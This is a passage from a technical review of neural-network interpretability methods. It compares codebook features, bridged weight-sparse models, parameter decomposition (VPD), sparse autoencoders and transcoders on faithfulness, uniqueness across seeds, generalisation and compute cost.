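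### Replacing activations with codes

An earlier method changes the activations themselves. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, insert a list of learned vectors, called codes, after a model's attention heads or MLP layers. At each token, the codebook finds the *k* codes whose directions are most similar to the activation *a* and replaces the activation with their sum:

*a* → Σ *c*ᵢ, summed over the *k* most similar codes

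Because only direction matters, (0.2, 0.1) and (20, 10) select the same codes. A code is therefore either on or off, and weak activations can't carry hidden information as they could with softmax linear units. This severely limits how much information the codes can convey. Choosing 8 codes out of 10,000 conveys at most 91 bits, while a list of 1,024 numbers stored at 4 bits each can convey 4,096.

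The researchers fine-tune a trained model together with the codes. The loss is the usual cross-entropy plus the squared difference between each activation and its replacement. The second term adjusts only the codes, because letting it change the rest of the network damaged performance.

| Model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles | Loss | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codes | 2.41 | 50.5% |
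| Same, 64 codes per attention head | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| Same, 8 codes per attention head | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 160 million parameters, no codes | 2.72 | 46.8% |

With 8 codes per head, the model performs only about as well as an ordinary model less than half its size, but its codes are fairly easy to use. When the researchers switched on codes that were active on texts about football, and kept them on throughout, the share of generated texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 95%.

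Tamkin and colleagues also tested the method on artificial sequences that move between 100 numbered states, with ten permitted moves from each. Codes in the MLP layers identified single states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. Replacing one state's codes with another's shifted the predictions almost entirely to the second state's permitted moves. This is strong causal evidence about the codebook model. But only about 64% of the moves this model generated were permitted, compared with 97% for the model without codes, so an explanation of how the codebook model moves between states can't fully explain how the model without codes does.

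In another experiment on the Wikipedia model, the researchers froze the original weights and trained only the codes. Accuracy fell from 46.2% to 31.2%, or to 28.4% if the codes learned only to reproduce the activations. The researchers didn't tune these versions exhaustively, so the true gap may be smaller. But the codes evidently work well largely because the rest of the network has adapted to them, so they describe the adapted network. All the steering experiments also used the adapted network.

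### Bridges to an unchanged model

In their work on weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues instead left a dense model unchanged and trained a sparse one to match it layer by layer. Before each attention layer and each MLP layer, a bridge translates between the two models' residual streams. Its encoder *f* turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, using a linear map followed by a rule that keeps only the largest values. Its decoder *g* is a linear map in the other direction. A bridge therefore resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that its latents are the activations of a second working model.

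If *d*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the dense and sparse activations at bridge *i*, the reconstruction loss is

Σ NMSE(*f*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ), *s*ᵢ) + NMSE(*g*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ), *d*ᵢ)

where NMSE is a normalised squared error. A small error can still ruin a prediction, so training also includes mixed forward passes. In one kind, the dense model processes the text up to some bridge, the encoder translates its activations, and the sparse model completes the prediction. In the other, the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. Both have a loss equal to the KL divergence from the dense model's own prediction. The ordinary pretraining loss applies to the sparse model as well.

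The mixed passes push the two models to do the same work at the same stage. Suppose the sparse model identifies the type of an opening quote in its first layer, but the dense model does so only in its third. If a mixed pass switches from the dense model to the sparse model after the second layer, the sparse model's remaining layers will lack information they need, and the prediction will be worse. Training a model only to match the final output would not penalize this mismatch.

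Training covers only passes that switch once between the dense and sparse models. A four-layer transformer has four attention layers and four MLP layers, so there are 256 ways to make each one dense or sparse, and only 14 of them switch exactly once. Replacing a single dense layer in the middle with its sparse counterpart requires two switches, so training never directly tests whether the sparse layer can do the same job alone.

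### Two steering tests

The researchers then used the sparse model to choose changes to the dense one. They pruned the sparse model to find a circuit for a task and picked by hand a channel that seemed both important and understandable. Next, they measured how the channel's activation differed between two versions of a prompt and used the bridge to translate this difference into a change in the dense model's activations:

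change in *d* = strength × (*s*(other prompt) − *s*(this prompt)) × *g*

where *s* is the activation of the chosen channel, and *g* here stands for the direction the bridge assigns to it, rescaled to suit the dense model. If the channel is 3 inside double quotes and −2 inside single quotes, for example, a strength of 1 adds −5 times that direction, and a strength of 0 changes nothing.

In the first test, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quote. The chosen channel, at the input to the last attention layer, indicated the quote type. Moving it towards its single-quote value steeply increased the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote.

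The second test used another sparse model, bridged to the same four-layer dense model. The task was to write a colon after `while True` but start a new line after `return True`. The chosen channel was at the input to the last MLP layer and was strongly negative on lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`. Changing it as if the line began with `while` made the dense model more likely to write a colon after `return True`, but the effect was less steep than in the first test. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a partial edit of the dense model's representation of how the line should end.

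Both changes had the expected effect on the original model, which is evidence that the sparse-attention and codebook experiments don't provide. But each change involved one hand-picked channel, and the researchers call the work preliminary. The changes could also have worked without the two models sharing a circuit. The translated direction may affect the output through a normally inactive pathway, as Makelov and colleagues showed can happen. Even if the dense model uses that direction to represent the quote type, it may compute or read it differently than the other model does.

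### Carrying a conclusion back to the original

Much of this problem disappears if the restructured model is used in place of the original. A company that replaced OLMo with its sparse-attention version would want an explanation of the version it was running, so differences from the old circuits wouldn't matter. It would still have to repeat its safety tests, because models with similar loss can behave differently on rare inputs. Making the same replacement with a bridged model is hardly practical, because weight-sparse models need at least 100 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability.

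If the original model stays in use, an explanation of the restructured model must also hold for the original. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem and apply it to sparse autoencoders and transcoders as well. A restructured model that matches the original's outputs may still contain circuits that the original lacks. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) found that even the match in outputs may not extend from familiar text to other text.

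Barez and colleagues suggest interchange interventions as one way to gather evidence. A researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the proposed explanation predicts. To compare two models, the researcher would make matching swaps in both. For the quote-closing circuit, the researcher would copy the quote type at the opening token, then check both the information that reaches the end of the string and the final prediction. If the results matched for every step of the circuit and many pairs of strings, it would be reasonable to say that the dense model closes strings in the same way. The first steering test covers only one of these steps and measures only the final prediction.

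Using such swaps as a training objective could also teach a stand-in to respond to interventions as the original does. The mixed passes already do this in part, but they exchange a whole residual stream at once rather than single variables. Barez and colleagues also hope for a mathematical limit on how much two models' internal computations can differ, given how well one model reconstructs the other.

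The sparse-attention models allow a more direct check, because every head keeps its place in the network. A researcher could ablate the nine copying heads in the original GPT-2 to see whether it stops copying, then keep only those nine to see whether it still copies. It probably wouldn't in the second test, since the original needed 61 heads by the same criterion. The nine might still be a real part of its mechanism, with the other heads duplicating their function or correcting errors.

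The conclusion that something is absent is harder to transfer from a stand-in to the original model. Researchers who find a circuit for deception in the stand-in can look for it and test it in the original, but if they find none, Barez and colleagues point out, they have learned only that they didn't find one in the stand-in. This matters for a proposal by Gao and colleagues to save computation by training bridged models only on narrow but important kinds of text, such as examples of deception or refusal. Nothing in that training would cause the sparse model to reproduce a circuit that the dense model uses only outside those examples.

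## What each approach can and cannot guarantee

Some properties of a decomposition follow from how researchers built it. For example, a weight fixed at zero can't carry a signal, and VPD's subcomponents and remainder always add up to the original weights. Researchers have to measure other properties, such as whether the parts have clear meanings or whether a second run would produce the same parts, because these depend on how training turned out.

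### Five conditions for an explanation

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its explanations meet five conditions. The definition suits the pre-decomposed models that they build themselves. It applies to one type of explanation at a time, such as a list of concepts and their contributions, and to a stated set of interventions, such as removing a concept.

| Condition | What it requires | Steerling-8B's concept layer |
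|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The parts named in the explanation help to compute the output | Holds by design |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention | Exact for changes made at the concept layer |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for the altered state | Holds by design for masked tokens; for concepts, depends on the size of the change |
| Interpretation | The description of each part is accurate | Needs measuring |
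| Coverage | The parts account for at least a chosen share of the prediction | Needs measuring |

Agreement has a precise form:

|Δ − Δ′| ≤ *ξ*

where Δ is the observed change in a token's logit, Δ′ is the change the explanation predicts, and *ξ* is the largest acceptable error. In the earlier baking example, removing the concept at the concept layer lowers the logit of "flour" by exactly the 1.6 it contributed, so the error is zero. Pushing the transformer's earlier activations away from baking has an effect that the sum can't predict. Agreement therefore depends on which interventions the definition covers.

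The condition is weaker than it looks for input tokens, because Madsen and colleagues score each token by masking it and measuring the change in the output, which is the same intervention the score should predict. The score is a prediction only for untested changes, such as masking two tokens together. Suppose a text mentions Paris twice, and either mention is enough for the model to predict "France". Masking one mention changes nothing, so both get a score of zero, but masking both could greatly lower the logit for "France".

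The first three conditions concern causes and the last two concern meaning, and a model can satisfy one group without the other. Concept leakage, for example, violates only the condition on interpretation.

### The same conditions after training

Madsen and colleagues accept that post-hoc methods can succeed, but argue that they offer no guarantee, because nobody trained the model to make the explanation valid. They think sparse autoencoders fail on agreement, since a direction that helps reconstruct an activation may not affect the output.

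However, the algebra behind Steerling-8B's exact agreement works for any model with a linear output head. A researcher could train an SAE on the final vector *h* of an ordinary model and keep the reconstruction error *ε* as a residual:

*h* = Σ *z*ᵢ*D*ᵢ + *c* + *ε*

Subtracting a latent while holding *ε* fixed changes each logit by exactly the latent's contribution, as subtracting a concept does in Steerling-8B. This exact match at the last layer therefore doesn't distinguish the two approaches.

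In normal use, neither an SAE's latents nor Steerling-8B's concept module affects the model's output. But Steerling-8B's training sometimes deleted the residual, so the model had to learn to predict from its concepts. The comparable test for an SAE is to replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure the loss, which for GPT-4 was considerably higher than normal. VPD's pieces are more plausibly native to the model than an SAE's latents, because they are parts of the model's own weights. Their effects pass through later nonlinear steps, though, so researchers have to measure whether the ablated model's output agrees with the original's, and thorough adversarial ablations found many cases where it didn't.

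Validity is the hardest condition to meet after training because it depends on how the model was trained, which later analysis can't change. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that keeping the reconstruction error isolates the effect of an edit, but doesn't ensure that the edited activation resembles one the model would naturally produce. An analyst can copy in values from real inputs, but the new combination may still be unlike any the model would produce. Some ordinary models happen to meet the condition for input tokens. The language model BERT, for example, was trained to fill in masked words, so masking a word to measure its importance gives the model the kind of input it was trained on.

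The definition also allows fine-tuning, which Madsen and colleagues say gives weaker guarantees. The codebook models meet the nativeness condition this way, because the fine-tuned network computes with the codes. In every case, interpreting a part requires a description that holds up on new text, including text that nearly fits the description but shouldn't activate the part. Labels chosen before training give the model a target, but somebody still has to check whether the model learned it.

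None of the five conditions requires a decomposition to be the only one that meets them.

### One matrix, infinitely many sums

Consider a layer that copies two input numbers to two outputs. Its weight matrix is the identity matrix *I*, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For any angle *θ*, take the directions *u* = (cos *θ*, sin *θ*) and *v* = (−sin *θ*, cos *θ*), which are at right angles. Then

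*I* = *uu*ᵀ + *vv*ᵀ

With the axes at 0 degrees, one piece copies the first number and the other copies the second. At 45 degrees, one piece outputs the average of the two numbers in both positions, and the other outputs half their difference, with opposite signs in the two positions. For the input (1, 0), these pieces give (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which add up to (1, 0). Every rotation of the axes gives an exact sum, and there are even more solutions if the pieces needn't be at right angles. An exact sum is therefore very weak evidence that the pieces are the right ones.

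VPD narrows the choice by asking how many pieces each input requires, so the answer depends on the data:

| Inputs | Pieces needed at 0° | Pieces needed at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Only one number is nonzero | 1 | 2 |
| The numbers are equal or opposite | 2 | 1 |
| Any direction is equally likely | 2 on almost every input | 2 on almost every input |

In the last case, no angle is better than the others, and it makes sense to treat the whole copying operation as one unit. Sparse weight decomposition instead minimizes the number of nonzero weights. The two factors have 4 nonzero weights at 0 degrees and 8 at 45 degrees, so it selects 0 degrees even when 45 suits the data better. Two reasonable definitions of simplicity can therefore lead to different divisions of the same matrix.

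### Two experts with the same job

Building a network in separate parts also doesn't guarantee that each part has a distinct function. Suppose a layer has two experts that run on every token, and each computes half of the correct output. The layer works perfectly, the experts share no weights, and both are used equally. But each does half of the translation, half of the arithmetic and half of everything else, so removing one weakens every ability without isolating any of them. The same is true if the experts split the work 30 to 70 or in any other proportion.

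Even if a model runs only one expert per token, training still determines how the experts divide the work. In the synthetic tasks of Mittal and colleagues, the resulting division was often poor.

The identity matrix is one network with many possible descriptions, whereas the example of the experts shows that one architecture allows many different networks. Once training is over, however, each expert computes a definite function that researchers can identify. Building in the parts therefore removes the need to choose boundaries afterwards, though the parts may not be worth studying.

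### Running the method again

One way to test whether a decomposition is unique is to repeat the training with a different seed, which sets the random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. The order of the latents is arbitrary, so they paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions had the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

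Paulo and Belrose compared two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 32,000 latents each, trained on the same layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, and found that they shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When they compared one Pythia SAE with eight others, about 35% of its latents had no counterpart in any of them. Agreement was lower for larger SAEs and higher after longer training. SAEs that used a ReLU and a penalty on the total activation of their latents were more consistent than TopK SAEs.

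Many of the latents that didn't recur were understandable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Yet its similarity to the latent it was paired with in the other SAE was only 0.10. A single SAE can therefore miss features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides activations in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model uses.

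In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to see which latents recur. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with those above, because it comes from a different model and from comparing only decoder directions. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

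The unstable latents were active on fewer tokens (0.18%, compared with 0.44% for stable ones) and more often responded to surface details such as word fragments. Removing them also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable latents, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable ones to compensate for how rarely they are active.

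The unstable directions did, however, lie in a similar region of activation space from one run to the next, which suggests that the SAEs often found the same subspace but represented it with different axes, as in the identity example. Some overlap between runs was unavoidable, since the region took up about 60% of the available dimensions. Better evidence that the directions weren't random is that a classifier trained to recognise them in one SAE worked almost as well on another.

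To measure VPD's consistency between two runs, Bushnaq and colleagues found the most similar direction in the second run for each direction in the first, then averaged the similarities.

| Decomposition | Average similarity between seeds |
|---|---|
| Transcoders, trained to match each layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained to match each layer | 0.61 |
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
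| Transcoders, trained to match the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained to match the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD directions before training | 0.13 |

Whole VPD subcomponents had a similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. This is lower than the similarity of the separate directions because the similarity of two rank-one subcomponents is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. For example, two subcomponents that match at 0.5 on both score 0.25. VPD's runs clearly had something in common, but they didn't find the same set of parts.

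Most of the gap between VPD and the more consistent transcoders seems to come from the training target. Matching every layer's output leaves less freedom than matching only the final output, and transcoders trained on the final output were slightly less consistent than VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these figures matter. They think a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case we should not expect any method to return the same one each time.

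High consistency wouldn't prove that a decomposition was right. A method that always returned the network's neurons would be perfectly consistent, even if every neuron were polysemantic. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the related point that an SAE latent's recurrence across runs doesn't confirm what the latent means.

### Seeds in models with built-in parts

Training a pre-decomposed model with a new seed produces a new model as well as new parts. If two runs divide the work differently, each division may still correctly describe its own model. However, researchers may have to start their analysis again with every new model.

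Madsen and colleagues argue that a shared list of concepts helps because it keeps the names and form of the explanation the same in every run. But two models with the same list could still attribute the same sentence to different concepts, and Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts aren't on such a list. Training two copies and comparing their explanations of the same outputs would show how much the list helps.

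Some evidence suggests that experts specialise consistently across training runs. *PRISM* (2026) trained a mixture of experts for images using several existing vision models as teachers. After matching the experts across seeds, it found that similar groups specialised in the same teachers each time. The divisions were sharp in the early and middle layers and more mixed in the deepest one. However, the teachers supplied much of the structure, and the comparison covers which teacher an expert follows rather than what the expert computes.

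The seed is only one source of variation. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports on models trained at five levels of weight sparsity, with three seeds at each level, and finds that a conclusion about circuits can depend on how they are extracted and compared. Built-in sparsity makes circuits small enough to test repeatedly in this way, but the tests are still necessary.

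### Eighty-five circuits for one function

Even with a fixed model, several explanations may pass the same test. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability determine a unique explanation.

Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every circuit by deleting everything outside it, and 85 circuits still computed XOR perfectly. The researchers then looked for logical operations, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activity of each neuron in a circuit. Each circuit had about 536 possible interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

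Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm and searched for neurons that responded to interventions in the same way as its steps. They tested two algorithms for XOR, "either, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which use different intermediate steps. They found perfect matches for both, in 159 different arrangements.

The problem grew with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to four functions, possibly because it left less of the network unused. Language models have far more neurons and perform far more tasks, so these results are hard to extrapolate to them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large models may behave differently, but say that anyone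 who expects the problem to disappear has to show why.

Part of the ambiguity comes from a lenient test, which a circuit passes if it works with the rest of the network removed, even if the removed neurons would normally interfere with it. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for what it leaves out. VPD's adversarial masks impose such a requirement, which should exclude some of these circuits, but VPD's results across seeds suggest that many decompositions would remain.

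The ambiguity comes from how researchers test an explanation, not from when the parts were created, although Madsen and colleagues cite this study in their case against post-hoc methods. The same problem can arise in a weight-sparse model, where the circuits that Gao and colleagues found depended on the search settings. A concept layer avoids the problem in the step from concepts to logits, because the trained model fixes each concept's contribution to a logit. The computation below that layer remains just as ambiguous.

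More than one decomposition may fit a trained network equally well, and whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Similarly, an engineer who wants to change how a model completes emoticons can use any decomposition that correctly predicts the effect of the edit. Correct predictions are not enough to conclude that a model has no mechanism for deception, because another decomposition that fits equally well might contain one.

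### New data and new conditions

A post-hoc explanation can also fail when the inputs change. In an early demonstration, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, researchers simplified transformers in several ways, including keeping only the main directions of their keys and queries. The simplified models behaved like the originals on familiar data, but they matched them less closely on new kinds of data, including programming languages absent from training. They often did worse there, although people often expect simpler models to generalise better. Anyone who relied on the simplification would have underestimated how well the original model generalised.

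Bushnaq and colleagues found a more recent failure that required no new text. They replaced all the MLP layers in their four-layer model with transcoders trained to preserve its final output. The transcoders could read activations from either the original model or the modified one, where they contain errors from the transcoders in earlier layers. A transcoder that faithfully imitated its layer should work about equally well with either.

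| Replacement | Increase in loss, original activations | Increase in loss, modified activations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on modified activations | 1.6 to 2.2 | as low as 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders evidently learned to compensate for the errors they encountered in training, so they matched the final output well even though they imitated the individual layers poorly. VPD had a higher loss than the best transcoders did in the condition they were trained in, but it was much more stable. The result doesn't apply directly to the transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues, who trained theirs to match each layer's output.

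A pre-decomposed model has no stand-in, so its parts are the model's actual parts on any input, but people's descriptions of those parts can still fail. For example, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's descriptions of individual weights passed much less often on new text than on the text used to write them. VPD has a similar limit, because the network that selects which pieces matter was trained on particular text and could select the wrong ones on other text.

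### Can a network be divided at all?

All these methods assume that the network has parts to find. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a property that a trained classifier may or may not have. Its definition requires one component for each class or group of classes, and the components must meet three conditions. Together, they may only rarely disagree with the original model near its decision boundary, where a small change to the input changes the predicted class. Any two components must have limited overlap, measured as the number of units they share divided by the number used by at least one of them. Each component must also be substantially smaller than the whole network.

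To test the definition, Lee and colleagues kept the weights fixed and, for each class, trained a mask that selected half of the units. They approximated the boundary as the 20% of inputs with the smallest gap between the two highest class scores. A network passed if disagreement on these inputs was at most 10%, allowing for sampling error, and no two components overlapped by more than 0.5.

| Model and task, or method | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | Result |
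|---|---|---|---|
| Small BERT, 14 types of encyclopedia entry | 5.2% | 0.36 | Pass |
| Small BERT, 4 types of news article | 21.3% | 0.40 | Fail |
| Wanda pruning, encyclopedia entries | 1.0% | 0.99 | Fail |

Two image classifiers also failed. Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers can be divided in this way and vision models can't, but one of their two language tasks failed too, so their results are weak evidence for a general difference.

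Wanda, an existing method for pruning individual weights, shows why the definition needs to limit overlap between components. Its 14 components preserved the predictions almost perfectly because they were near-copies of the same network. The definition formalises the earlier point that matching outputs isn't enough. It also allows for a negative answer, which most work on decomposition does not.

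However, the limit on overlap is fairly loose. Two random halves of a network share a quarter of its units and together use three quarters, which gives an overlap of 0.33. The largest overlap in the successful case, 0.36, is only slightly higher, so its components are about as distinct as random halves. The choice of units mattered, since other methods that removed half the neurons disagreed with the original on more than a third of the boundary inputs. But the result could mean the network has many overlapping ways to recognise each class, rather than a separate part for each.

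The definition also covers only classifiers and doesn't require anyone to understand the components. Low overlap doesn't show that components have different functions, either. For example, the two experts that each do half of every task have zero overlap because they share no neurons.

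## How to compare decompositions fairly

Comparing a pre-decomposed model with a post-hoc decomposition is hard because it usually involves two different models. Suppose a circuit in a weight-sparse transformer has 20 connections, and a circuit for the same task in an ordinary transformer has 300. The sparse design may have made the computation simpler, or the sparse model may have learned less. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to match the two models on some property, and the result can depend on which property they choose.

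### Equal loss, equal compute or equal size

Gao and colleagues found that circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model with similar loss, meaning the two predicted text about equally well. But the sparse model needed far more compute to reach that loss.

Consider a sparse model with a billion weights, of which a million are nonzero. It has at least four possible dense counterparts:

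| What is equal | The dense model | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Predicts text equally well | It needed far less compute |
| Training compute | Had the same budget | It predicts text much better |
| Stored weights | Has a billion weights | It has 1,000 times as many connections |
| Nonzero weights | Has a million weights | The positions of its weights carry no information |

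The last problem arises because a sparse model also stores information in which weights are nonzero. In this example, this adds about 11 bits per nonzero weight to the 16 or 32 bits that normally store the weight's value.

The equal-loss result doesn't tell us what would happen at equal compute, because a better model can have larger or smaller circuits. In the sparse models, extra width made the circuits smaller, while extra training data generally made them larger. This also complicates matching on loss, since a small dense model trained for a long time can reach the same loss as a large one stopped early. If dense circuits also grow with more data, the result would depend on which of these models was the baseline.

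The comparison also depends on how circuit size is measured. Gao and colleagues count connections. Suppose both models use ten residual channels that feed ten neurons. In the dense model, every channel connects to every neuron, which makes 100 connections. If only a fifth of these are nonzero in the sparse model, its circuit has 20 connections and counts as five times smaller, although both circuits have the same number of nodes. Having fewer connections makes a circuit easier to follow, but it doesn't show that the model concentrates the task in fewer nodes.

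The most important gap is that Gao and colleagues pruned the dense baseline only in its own neurons and channels, not in the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a transcoder. The 16-fold difference is therefore between a weight-sparse model and an undecomposed dense model, so it can't show whether building the parts in works better than recovering them after training. They mention earlier SAE circuits with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections, but those came from other models and tasks.

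Korznikov and colleagues leave a similar gap in their work on TopK neurons. They matched their models unusually well, training all 35 on the same data in the same order, with the same random seed, and including a dense model of every width. But they compared the AutoInterp scores of sparse neurons only with those of dense neurons, and the latents of a transcoder fitted to the dense model might score much higher than its neurons. Yang and colleagues did compare the neurons of their mixture-of-experts model with SAE latents from GPT-2, but their model had more active parameters.

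A fair comparison also needs an equally good search for circuits in both models. A dense model pruned with less effort would appear to need larger circuits than it does. Gao and colleagues' learned pruning found much smaller circuits than a simpler method that ranks nodes by their gradients, but it takes 5,120 pruning jobs per model (256 for each of 20 tasks).

### Counting the whole cost

A post-hoc decomposition looks cheap if we count only the training of the original model, and a pre-decomposed model looks cheap if we count only the decomposition step it avoids. A full account includes

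total cost = training + decomposition + description + running the model

If training an ordinary model takes 1 unit of compute, training VPD's importance function adds about 2 by the earlier estimate. The total is about 3, plus the compute for repeatedly running the original model with different masks. A weight-sparse model of similar ability takes 100 to 1,000 units to train, and running it takes more compute by a similar factor, whereas VPD leaves the original model in use with no increase in running compute. Even if VPD needed ten times as much compute relative to training, it would still need less than weight sparsity. Other built-in designs, such as TopK neurons, need far less compute than weight sparsity, so this comparison doesn't show that VPD needs less than all of them.

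Which approach takes less compute can depend on how many versions of a model a developer has to explain. Suppose a built-in design adds 30% to training compute, and a post-hoc decomposition takes 10% of training compute. For one model, the decomposition takes less. If the developer fine-tunes the model into five versions and decomposes each one, the decompositions take 50%, which is more than the built-in design added. The built-in parts would remain after fine-tuning, but their functions might have changed, so somebody would have to check the descriptions again with either approach.

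Weaker predictions are another drawback, which we can express in terms of compute. On the figures above, a weight-sparse model recovers roughly 0.1% to 1% of its pretraining compute, compared with 8% to 27% for VPD. These percentages are only loosely comparable because they come from different models. The sparse model's weaker predictions also affect everyone who uses it, while VPD's higher loss affects only the explanation.

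Describing components takes little compute if a language model does it. Bushnaq and colleagues had one label 10,000 VPD subcomponents, using at most 30 excerpts of 41 tokens for each. That is at most about 12 million tokens, compared with the 13 billion used for the decomposition. Careful human work is harder to scale, since each of the weight-sparse circuits took a researcher about a day.

### VPD against transcoders

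Two post-hoc methods are easier to compare, because researchers can apply both to the same model. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on their four-layer language model. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the loss rose for a given number of active parts. The methods have different kinds of parts, so the researchers counted them in three ways:

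- active parts per module, where a module is one weight matrix for VPD and one layer's latents for a transcoder
- active parts per reconstructed MLP output, which allows for VPD's use of two matrices in each MLP and for cross-layer latents that write to several layers
- the total number of parameters in the active parts.

The parts differ a lot in size. The model's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. A rank-one piece of an MLP matrix connects the two, so it needs 3,840 numbers. A transcoder latent bypasses the neurons and needs 768 numbers for the direction it reads and another 768 for each layer it writes to.

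| Part | Numbers it holds |
|---|---|
| Rank-one piece of an MLP matrix | 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 |
| Per-layer transcoder latent | 768 + 768 = 1,536 |
| Cross-layer latent that writes to four layers | 768 + 4 × 768 = 3,840 |

Two decompositions can rank in either order on sparsity, depending on whether we count active parts per module or per MLP output. Suppose VPD uses 10 active pieces in each of an MLP's two matrices, and a per-layer transcoder uses 16 active latents. VPD looks sparser per module, with 10 parts against 16, but it uses 20 parts per MLP output, where the transcoder still uses 16. The transcoder's description is also smaller if we count the numbers in the active parts, since its latents hold 24,576, about a third of the 76,800 in the VPD pieces.

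In the real comparison, VPD increased loss less than the standard transcoders did for a given count under all three definitions, so its lead didn't depend on the choice of definition.

Even a parameter count leaves out some of what makes a description hard to understand. A transcoder latent has its own simple activation rule and adds a fixed direction to the output. But VPD's subcomponents in the first MLP matrix write to 3,072 neurons, each with a nonlinear function, so the effect of one subcomponent can depend on which others are active. A small number of parts can also hold a lot of detail. The 205 subcomponents that VPD uses per token contain between 315,000 and 787,000 numbers, depending on how many come from MLP matrices. That is far more than anyone could read, although it is only 1% to 3% of the weights that VPD decomposed.

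Counts of active parts also ignore the size of the list from which they come. It takes 12 bits to identify one latent out of 4,096 and 15 bits to identify one out of 32,768. When Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents into larger mechanisms, they use a cost that includes this:

cost of an active group = log₂(*k*) + α*r*

where *k* is the number of groups, *r* is the group's total rank, and α sets how much the rank matters. They did not use this cost to compare VPD with transcoders, and it would still depend on the choice of α. They acknowledge that nobody has a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

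### Matching the training target

VPD's lead may also have come from its training objective. VPD is trained to preserve the model's final output, while standard transcoders are trained to reproduce the output of each layer, including details that hardly affect the prediction. A test based on the final loss therefore favors VPD.

Bushnaq and colleagues then trained transcoders to preserve the final output too, and VPD no longer did better. With 16 active latents per layer, per-layer transcoders that read the original model's activations raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. But these transcoders failed badly when they had to read activations altered by other transcoders.

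The researchers also trained some transcoders one layer at a time, still on the final output. Replacing a single layer raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19. Replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99, more than the 0.52 to 0.76 we would expect if the single-layer increases added together. With VPD, the loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 whether it replaced one layer or all four.

Bushnaq and colleagues regard VPD's higher loss in the matched conditions as an expected consequence of faithfulness. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't rule out another explanation. VPD's training masks random parts of random matrices, so it covers many conditions, while each transcoder was trained in only one. Some of VPD's stability may come from this variety rather than from its use of the model's own weights. Training a transcoder on a mixture of original and altered activations would help separate the two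 explanations.

The methods also received very different amounts of training. The transcoders were trained on 500 million tokens, about a twenty-sixth of VPD's total. If we estimate computation as weights multiplied by tokens, VPD's importance function used about 70 times as much as a set of per-layer transcoders with 32,000 latents per layer. More training might have improved the transcoders, so the comparison doesn't show which method would be better with the same amount of training computation.

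The results favor transcoders trained on the final output if the goal is a short description that works in one known condition, and VPD if the description must still work when the rest of the model changes.

### Scores that random parts can match

A low loss and a small number of parts don't show that the parts are meaningful. Researchers use other scores to test this, but a good score means little unless meaningless parts score worse. Lamsiyah and colleagues point to two controls. In a 2026 study separate from the one on TopK neurons, Korznikov and other colleagues randomized components of SAEs, and the resulting baselines matched trained SAEs on some metrics. Heap and colleagues instead randomized the language model and trained the SAEs normally. In several settings, the SAEs received similar automated interpretability scores whether the transformer was trained or random.

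A transformer with random weights can produce latents that are easy to describe because its input still has structure. The word "Tuesday", for example, produces a different activation from other words. An SAE can learn a latent for it, and a language model can describe that latent accurately, although the transformer has learned nothing about days of the week. If latents from a trained model score 0.85 and latents from a random one score 0.80, most of the 0.85 is not evidence of what the model learned.

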